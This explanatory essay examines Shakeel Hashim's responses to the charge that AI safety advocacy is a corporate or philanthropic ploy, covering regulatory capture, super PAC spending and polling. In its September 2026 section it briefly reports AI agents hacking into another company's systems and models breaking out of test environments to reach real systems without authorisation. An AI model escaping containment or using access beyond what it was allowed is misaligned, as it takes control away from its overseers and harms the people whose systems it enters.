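# Shakeel Hashim's replies to the claim that AI safety is an industry ploy

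## Who is Shakeel Hashim, and which claims about AI safety does he answer?

Shakeel Hashim is a journalist in London and the founder and editor-in-chief of Transformer, a publication about the power and politics of artificial intelligence. Some of his work answers a long-standing charge against AI safety advocacy, the "industry-ploy claim" that warnings about AI risk serve the interests of AI companies or their wealthy backers and are neither sincere nor well founded. AI safety advocacy means campaigning, lobbying and public communication in favour of rules or restraint to reduce severe risks from AI. The most severe is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

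The claim that AI safety is an industry ploy has been made by a White House adviser, an antitrust writer and several columnists on the left who would disagree with the adviser on most other issues. They do not all mean the same thing by it.

### From The Economist to Transformer

Hashim studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and worked as a growth manager at Protocol, a technology news site, before becoming a news editor at The Economist, according to Giving What We Can's *Shakeel Hashim*, an older biographical page. He also worked at Finimize, a financial news company. He then moved into advocacy as head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and its donors fund much AI safety work. Hashim also advised many AI safety organisations on their communications. He therefore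 knows the people whom the industry-ploy claim accuses and once helped them make their case, and his critics can easily hold that against him. He disclosed the job at the Centre and the advisory work in the post that launched Transformer in 2024.

The newsletter had existed for a year by then as a private weekly summary for a few hundred AI professionals in government, academia and non-profits. Hashim called the public version "unashamedly opinionated" and stated his opinions at the start: AI is a very big deal, governments need to regulate it, and the powers at play need more scrutiny. One of his first articles looked at Meta's AI lobbyists. Another covered the dispute between the "ethics" camp, which worries mostly about present harms such as bias, and the "safety" camp, which worries about catastrophe. Hashim argued that the dispute was a convenient distraction for Big Tech.

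By January 2025 he was also grants director at Tarbell, the non-profit that houses Transformer and pays for reporting on AI. In *38.4*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked him what divides journalists from AI researchers. Hashim answered that many reporters took talk of imminent human-level AI for marketing. He thought their scepticism "very justified", because technologists had made grand claims before and had often been wrong. But he said of the current claims, "I think this isn't just marketing hype", because the researchers believed them and he saw good reasons to think they might succeed. His remark concerns forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It is a partial defence of the people who warn of danger, but it leaves open who gains from the warnings.

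In September 2025 Hashim expanded Transformer, until then mostly a one-person newsletter, into a newsroom. His relaunch post introduced Jasper Jackson, formerly of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, as managing editor, Celia Ford as a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area, and an opinion section for outside contributors under Jamie Condliffe. The publication's stated position is milder than Hashim's own. According to its *Editorial standards and ethics*, Transformer holds that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to AI that will radically reshape it, but takes no position on how likely that is or when it might happen. The same document names Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of AI safety work, as Transformer's main funder.

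### What regulatory capture means

The most respectable form of the industry-ploy claim uses an economics term, regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, sets two conditions for capture: the policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have produced it. Under this definition, it is not capture if a company lobbies for a rule that then serves the public, or lobbies for a bad rule and loses.

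In the classic model, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms want strict rules because such rules keep newcomers out. An AI safety law might do this by requiring every developer of advanced models to run tests and audits that cost, say, $10 million a year. A firm with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. Licences could go further, because a developer without one could not train or sell a model at all, and large firms have lawyers and relationships with regulators that help them get one.

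Limits on open models would hurt a different set of rivals. Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make a model run, so anyone can download and alter them, and the developer can't recall them. A law that held developers answerable for every later use would inconvenience a company that sells access through its own servers, but it could put a company that gives its model away out of business. Lawmakers can ease the burden on small developers by exempting them, but exempting open models may defeat the purpose of the law.

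The mechanism is coherent, but that doesn't establish that AI companies are using it. Most of the specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared instead that industry influence would produce weak rules, or none. The use of policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One economist said that regulatory barriers to entry were beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the price of training already shuts small firms out. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. Seventeen interviews is a small sample, and these took place well before the events of 2026. Still, they show that a firm may be attempting capture whether it fights safety rules or supports them. Wei and colleagues also doubted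 the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, which seemed to serve the accusers' own interests.

### Four versions of the claim

Critics who call AI safety a ploy may mean any of four things, the simplest being that warnings of danger help sell the product. The blogger Alexander (2026), who rejects this argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, summarises it as the idea that an AI system clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for your business. The example that drew most attention came in April 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack software. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the test had been much easier than a real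 attack, with protective "sandboxing" turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. Epoch AI's review of June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, supports him only in part. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. Marcus was not arguing against regulation, as he thought the demonstration proved that "we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order".

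Other critics focus more on what the public stops discussing than on what the companies sell. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an Intercept column of 14 September, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" of not addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines just as the executives raised the alarm. She said she would not guess what the executives believe, and her argument about the effect of their words would hold even if they were sincere.

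Two days later, Barrett (2026) went further in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* and called the warnings a "misdirection play". He complained that the chief executives talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise treats extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed. The general worry has some basis. In 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, the specialists named agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems policymakers discuss, as a channel of industry influence. But the agenda they described consisted largely of arguments against regulation, such as the race with China.

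The specific charge of regulatory capture entered the political argument on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

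The dispute widened within a week. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement against "inaccurate claims" about its policies. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that wanted to use California to make law for the whole country. Some of the facts behind the charge are undisputed. Anthropic had opposed preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI, and it was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, a Californian transparency law. But by Nolan's account SB 53 asks for more transparency from leading AI developers, including Anthropic, so it would be an odd way to crush start-ups, unless one thinks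 it a first step towards heavier regulation.

In September 2026, the antitrust writer Matt Stoller made a similar accusation in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. He argued that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" while their companies, which were probably unprofitable, competed fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese open models, and while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. He granted that the technology was improving and that some dangerous things had happened, but he was more alarmed that the people who build AI might decide how to govern it. He objected that nobody was governing the companies properly, whereas Sacks had objected that states were regulating them.

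The remaining version of the claim blames philanthropists. Sacks gave it its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", in November 2025. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks argued that a network of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI with a $1 billion campaign. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

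The poll is weak evidence, because Americans and Chinese people differ in many ways besides their exposure to Moskovitz's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection to Roytburg. He argued that most people who feared AI feared cheating, bias and job losses, which were not the fears the billionaires were paying to spread. That was fair in 2025 but would be harder to maintain a year later. Barrett describes a meeting with a member of Congress in suburban New Jersey in September 2026, at which his neighbours asked about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world.

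### September 2026

People in the suburbs were asking such questions mostly because of a run of news. In July, AI agents made by OpenAI hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years doing research at the two companies, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

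Coxon anticipated the accusation of hype and denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". It did not look much like one, since he was accusing his own employer of recklessness. But suspicion grew when a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called Coxon correct and said that the company had no plan yet. A sympathetic reader would see this as a remarkable admission, but Stoller saw staff of a company about to hold a vast share sale describing their product as powerful enough to end civilisation.

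Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay that called for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one in July "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that weekend that "pacing" would be worth the drawbacks. People who called AI safety an industry ploy had always had to explain why companies would talk down their own product, and now they had to explain why the heads of two fierce rivals would call for a slowdown at almost the same time. To many people, the timing looked like collusion.

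President Trump gave the bluntest explanation on 14 September, when he wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, took a call from Trump during a podcast recording and agreed that there was too much alarm.

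Much of the left was sceptical too. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the real motive for a slowdown might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money, and asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump a fool for wanting no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. But Futrelle (2026), also on the left, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

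### Why one answer will not do

Some of these accusations contradict each other. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting regulation because it would profit. Strict rules could ruin one company and enrich another, but a critic who makes both charges against the same company should explain which rules would ruin it and which would enrich it. Wimbish and Dayen's suspicion differs from both, because a firm can want relief from a ruinous spending race without wanting to keep anyone out of the market.

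A good reply to one critic may therefore fail to answer another. Evidence that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say counts heavily against the hype version. It doesn't answer Lennard, who set the question of belief aside, and it does little to answer Stoller, since a company can profit from an employee's honest fear. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. That makes it very hard to believe that company publicists invented the worry. Anyone persuaded by Weiss-Blatt's map, however, will want to know who paid for the academics' research, and only financial records can settle that. Those records would not show whether a particular safety law favours large firms, which requires reading the law itself.

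## How does Hashim answer the charge of conspiracy and regulatory capture?

Hashim answered the charge piecemeal, in newsletter essays about current news written between October 2025 and September 2026. He mostly argued about strategy, such as which allies safety advocates should keep and which politicians would regret ignoring them, and addressed the question of bad faith only as it came up.

### A bargain with the industry

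When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, safety advocates were already arguing about whether to make a deal over preemption, the federal override of state AI laws that Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry wanted. Two policy writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, advised them to accept preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI (the most capable models), even if that meant abandoning allies who cared more about child safety or jobs. Leicht thought those issues would soon leave little attention for frontier safety. He also feared the industry's new super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them.

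Hashim called this "a terrible idea" in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He thought the threat from the super PACs was overstated. They were modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and he saw only weak evidence that Fairshake had swung elections, though it had successfully advertised its power to do so. Preemption also lacked support in the Senate, where its backers had failed to find 50 votes for a moratorium on state AI laws and would probably need 60 next time. Democrats would demand exemptions, starting with child safety, and each new exemption would probably lose Republican votes.

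He also warned that dropping the rest of the coalition would vindicate the critics who portray safety advocates "as conniving and in bed with industry". Safety groups would have helped companies escape state laws on subjects from children's chatbots to automated hiring, in exchange for the rules the groups most wanted. Hashim preferred a smaller trade, in which Congress would pass transparency rules for frontier AI, give a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the federal body that tests AI models), and perhaps require testing. In return, it would preempt state law on those subjects only.

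This is advice on how to avoid deserving the accusation, and it leaves open whether safety advocates already deserve it. Later in the same newsletter, Hashim quoted Sacks's attack on Anthropic and remarked only that Sacks "did not respond well" to Clark's musings. He also quoted Krishnan, the other White House adviser, who credited safety organisations with good technical work but said they lacked "epistemic humility on their biases" and hired people who thought alike. Hashim did not answer this criticism either. Krishnan's criticism deserved an answer more than Sacks's did, because it could be right even if nobody in AI safety is lying.

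His scepticism about the super PACs looks half right a year later. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the largest of them, which AI investors and executives had launched to oppose strict regulation, as being in "dire straits". But a super PAC can achieve its aims without winning races. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) relays a Politico report that strategists in three top House races had told Democratic candidates to avoid the subject of AI regulation, for fear of a wave of spending by technology groups.

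### Doubts about the populist left

Six months after telling safety advocates to stand by their coalition, Hashim expressed unease about it in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just released a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws that made AI "safe and effective", shared out its economic gains and stopped it from raising utility bills. Hashim complained that the bill defined neither "safe" nor "effective" and had no plan for an international treaty, without which a US ban might move AI development to countries with fewer safeguards.

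Hashim was more worried about the politics. Sanders had talked at length about existential risk when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez had used the word "existential" too, but about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim expected her to succeed Sanders as leader of the populist left and wondered whether the movement would still be concerned about extinction. He wrote that safety was already "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and cited Leicht's observation that environmental and labour groups had bigger lobbies and more voters behind them.

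The suspicion was mutual. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, had accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development", a mild version of the industry-ploy claim from the people Hashim wanted as allies. Hashim reported the remark as a sign of strain and did not contest it. He still thought populism might be the only way for existential risk to get a hearing, because he considered it "optimistic, if not naive" to expect strong rules from technocrats.

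The essay contains some evidence against Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex", though Hashim did not use it for that purpose. If effective altruist donors had manufactured the public's hostility to AI, it would probably centre on the danger those donors fear most. In the coalition Hashim describes, that danger came well behind jobs and electricity bills. Adelstein had made much the same point about voters. The evidence is fairly weak, since donors can start a campaign and then lose control of it.

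### The executive order of June 2026

Hashim was at his most confident in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on AI. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* explains that companies would voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for testing. If a model passed a classified threshold for hacking ability, the government would get exclusive access for up to 30 days, apparently so that it could secure critical infrastructure before attackers got anything similar. This was quite a change for the administration. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, and Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" a month later.

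Hashim argued that safety advocates had long predicted that models would become powerful enough to threaten national security and that governments would then have to regulate them. Accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly and with few legal limits, had denied that such models would come, so they saw no need for special rules. They had direct access to the president and the most sympathetic administration they could have hoped for, but after Anthropic released Mythos, Trump acted despite Sacks's efforts. Hashim concluded that "what the models could do mattered more" than that access. On this account, the policy reversed because opponents of regulation had wrongly expected models to stay weak, and a conspiracy of safety advocates is not needed to explain it.

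The argument is good in form because it relies on people who had strong political reasons to dismiss the danger. But Anthropic raised the alarm, and a critic who thinks the Mythos announcement was a sales pitch will conclude that it persuaded the White House. Hashim has to reply that Mythos really was dangerous. He wrote that it "very clearly" presented national security risks, which is rather stronger than Epoch AI's mixed verdict on its hacking ability.

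He also presented a modest order as a surrender. By contrast, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that accelerationists were still in charge and that the administration had "little appetite to regulate the booming AI industry". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) cited Section 3(c), under which nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. Hashim acknowledged that the scheme was voluntary and that Trump might change his mind. Yet he declared that whether the government should regulate the most powerful models was "no longer a question", and by mid-September Trump was calling the risk a hoax.

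### What the polls can support

Hashim replied to Trump twice that week. On 16 September, he argued in The Guardian that the president's stance was bad policy. Two days later, he called it "terrible politics, too", citing mostly polling, in the lead essay of a newsletter by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*.

Hashim first cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm is unrelated to the US political group of the same name, which supports AI safety candidates. Of those questioned, 17% thought destruction "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant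 and 26% called it moderate. Only 22% thought the risk was very small or absent (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The majority therefore depends on people who chose "moderate", a word that could mean almost any probability.

Hashim next says that 60% of voters, and 65% of swing voters, believe AI executives are "telling the truth about real dangers". He also says that 60% would slow AI down to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". He names no pollster for either claim. Public First asked similar questions and found less agreement. Given a choice between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing for the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. About half thought that the leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing. Polls can't settle whether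 executives are sincere or whether they are right, and these are separate questions because a person can sincerely believe something false.

Hashim acknowledged that AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that matter to voters, about level with crime, according to the pollster David Shor. Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), had ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January, when it had already risen faster than any other issue over the past year. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in early summer thought human extinction from AI likely, but just 6% put AI among their top two issues. Hashim's forecast that Trump's position would "come back to bite him" therefore rested on where opinion was heading. He pointed to Republicans in close races who had already shifted, among them Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate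 in Michigan, who said "we must slow down development of AI". A PAC funded by Trump was attacking a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centres.

Later polls also found widespread concern, which is evidence against the view that only a few activists fear AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though people worried much more about humans using AI to harm one another.

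Trump, however, alleged a conspiracy to frighten the public, and if it had succeeded, polls would show a frightened public. Public First began its fieldwork five days after Coxon's resignation and one day after Amodei's essay, at the height of the supposed campaign. Politics also seems to shape these answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. The liberal figure has since risen to 61%, while the conservative one has stayed at about 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so people probably take some of their alarm, or their calm, from the politicians and media they trust. That falls well short of showing that billionaires bought the result, but Hashim's polls can't rule it out.

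### "Just do it"

The same newsletter, by Hashim and colleagues, reprinted Sacks's most awkward challenge, which was to the companies themselves. If Amodei and Altman were scared of their unreleased models, Sacks wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that they set the pace of frontier development, so they could agree not to build superintelligence. Demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail, and if they would not act, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Vance said something similar about companies that build Frankenstein and then ask the government for rules. Hashim did not reply to either man in that newsletter.

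The usual reply is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Suppose two companies both think a slower race would be safer. If the first slows down alone, the second takes its customers and builds the dangerous system at about the same time anyway. If the second slows down, the first gains by continuing to race. So both race, even though both can sincerely want someone to restrain them at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term after the Hugging Face breach in July. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that in the same week more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government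 to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly thought that they could not safely slow the race on their own.

Sacks is wrong to treat a refusal to stop as proof of a bid for regulatory capture, because a frightened company in a race would also refuse. He has a better argument when he says that the leading companies could try to agree among themselves, though they would have to worry about antitrust law, which is hostile to agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and about Chinese developers who hadn't signed. Some restraint is possible without a new law, since Altman said that the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Altman also explained in September that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping",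 and Sacks could reasonably ask how frightened Altman was.

### Sincere people and self-serving rules

Even if the executives mean what they say, they could still write rules that favour their own companies, and Hashim's essays do little to answer this objection. The Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) recalls the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could fly which routes in the United States. In 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, the term for a big long-distance airline. Nobody had to lie about the dangers of flying for this to happen. Regulators who hear mainly from established firms can come to treat those firms' habits as the standard for good practice.

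The same thing could happen with AI. A company that already runs elaborate tests before each release will tend to think that safety consists of such tests, and will recommend them to Congress in good faith. If Congress required them, a smaller developer with a cheaper method that works just as well would have to adopt the expensive one. The executives' honesty might make matters worse, because lawmakers would trust them more. Stoller can therefore object to companies designing their own oversight without proving that anyone is pretending. People can also share this worry without doubting the technology. Barack Obama, whom Hashim and colleagues quoted in September, said that AI's potential impact was "not overhyped" and that "voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough".

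Hashim would presumably agree with Obama, since his October 2025 proposal relied on federal law and a public testing body. But he did not discuss in these essays whether the duties he wanted would be harder on small developers than on Anthropic or OpenAI, which is the concern behind the charge of regulatory capture.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Alexander called every version of the claim that AI safety is a corporate plot "clearly false". He gave three reasons, which are his own and not Hashim's.

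The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Hashim cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. A majority took extinction seriously as a possibility, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey makes up for the biggest weakness of Hashim's polling, which covered people with no special knowledge of AI just after a week of alarming headlines. The researchers know the technology, though they may be no better than anyone else at forecasting its effects on the world. They also answered two years before Coxon resigned, so the companies' appeals of 2026 cannot have frightened them.

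Alexander also cites well-known individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for helping invent deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Risking $2 million to criticise an employer is hard to explain as marketing. Alexander is careless in places, as when he says that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company just after telling readers that he had quit Google. A list of people who left in alarm also can't show how many of their colleagues felt no alarm and stayed.

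His second reason is that Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI before Anthropic existed. In October 2013, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. OpenAI did not exist then either, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be brought to cooperate. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired that year, proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and later a donor to Leading the Future, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

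Hashim offers nothing comparable on whether the executives are sincere, and in Amodei's case the record is persuasive evidence that he is. If he was hoping for cooperation between rival developers in 2017, he can hardly have invented the idea of a coordinated slowdown to sell shares in 2026. But this history would do little to reassure Stoller, because he fears a coalition of AI companies that shapes its own rules, and Amodei seems to have wanted something like that for nine years.

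Alexander's last reason is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Public First's results support him on the hype version, since 48% of the country wants to pause AI development, which would be a bad result for an advertising campaign. He is less convincing on regulatory capture, where "clearly false" goes too far. A company might accept a frightened public in return for rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. And if Wimbish and Dayen are right about how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending, a slowdown that also bound their competitors would save both companies a great deal of money.

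## What has Hashim reported about the money against AI regulation?

In August 2025, less than two months before Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, Hashim reported that AI investors and executives were raising money to prevent regulation. His Transformer article *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* covered the launch of Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in funding. Its backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Hashim thought they meant to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation".

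### A plan borrowed from crypto

The network copied Fairshake, which with its affiliates spent about $135 million in 2024. Fairshake helped politicians who were friendly to crypto and attacked those who weren't, often in advertisements that never mentioned crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully". The strategy can also work on politicians the super PAC never attacks, because they see a colleague attacked and keep quiet. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's former spokesman, became one of Leading the Future's two leaders.

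Hashim wrote in August that Fairshake had shown that "such spending gets results", since it had won almost all its races. By October he was telling safety advocates that the evidence for this was weak. His later view was sounder. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto PACs spend fairly small sums in many races that their favoured candidates are almost certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and raises the PACs' success rate. In 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

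Leading the Future's main super PAC collects large gifts and passes some of the money to two others, Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. These super PACs can tell people how to vote, but they must publish their donors. The network also includes Build American AI, which campaigns for the network's policies. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may do political work without publishing its donors. A member of Congress therefore hears the case for a law from one group and knows that another could spend millions in the next primary.

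Even the super PACs' filings leave gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Chris Lehane and OpenAI's staff

In March 2026, Transformer published *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, by the freelance journalist Issie Lapowsky. She interviewed 18 people and reported that Lehane, who had started Fairshake, also advised on the creation of Leading the Future.

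The network's first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress and had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. In its advertisements, the network accused him of "enabling ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Bores has said he left Palantir over its contract with ICE. Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores more than a year before the election, and Bores told Lapowsky that it did so this early "to try to scare anyone else from taking action".

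In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a statement of 1 June, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman and his wife Anna supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct the network's work. Transformer challenged this account the same month in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an investigation to which Hashim contributed reporting. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that no group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

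Leamer's messages don't prove that OpenAI paid. He also wrote that Leading the Future funds his group, so he may have been calling the Brockmans' gift to the super PAC OpenAI's money. That reading is compatible with all the denials, but it would still mean that a senior figure in the network did not see the gift as purely personal. Outsiders can't check, because Build American AI's donors are secret.

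Transformer also reported that the network's positions were changing along with OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety law, shortly after OpenAI did. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. A year earlier, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for preemption. The change might be due to OpenAI's influence or to the public mood.

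OpenAI's employees had confronted Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. At the end of September, Brockman told them that he had no plans to give it a second $25 million, Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), drawing on internal Slack messages, credited the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. The Brockmans had promised $50 million in total, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, and had already paid half of it. Hashim later wrote that Brockman had "pulled a $25m donation", which could be misread to mean that he took back money he had already given. Hashim also noted that Transformer's own coverage had reportedly helped to provoke the protest.

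### What happened to the $140 million

In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Six months later, Hashim and Irwin reported that the network had spent only $28.4 million, had a little over $20 million left and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. About $90 million seems to be missing, mostly because these sums measure different things.

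The $140 million total came from the network itself. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported it alongside the filings for the first quarter of 2026, when the main super PAC received $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. By June, the main super PAC had received a total of $75 million, according to The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to the network. That matches the sum of the three largest gifts listed by Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, which were $25 million each from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans.

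Roughly $65 million of the claimed total never appeared as gifts to the main super PAC. The Brockmans' unpaid $25 million would explain part of the gap if the network counted promises. Other donors may have given directly to affiliates, including Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Transfers can also inflate a total. In the first quarter the main super PAC gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, so adding up the receipts of all three committees counts that $10 million twice. The public records do not show how much of the gap each of these explains.

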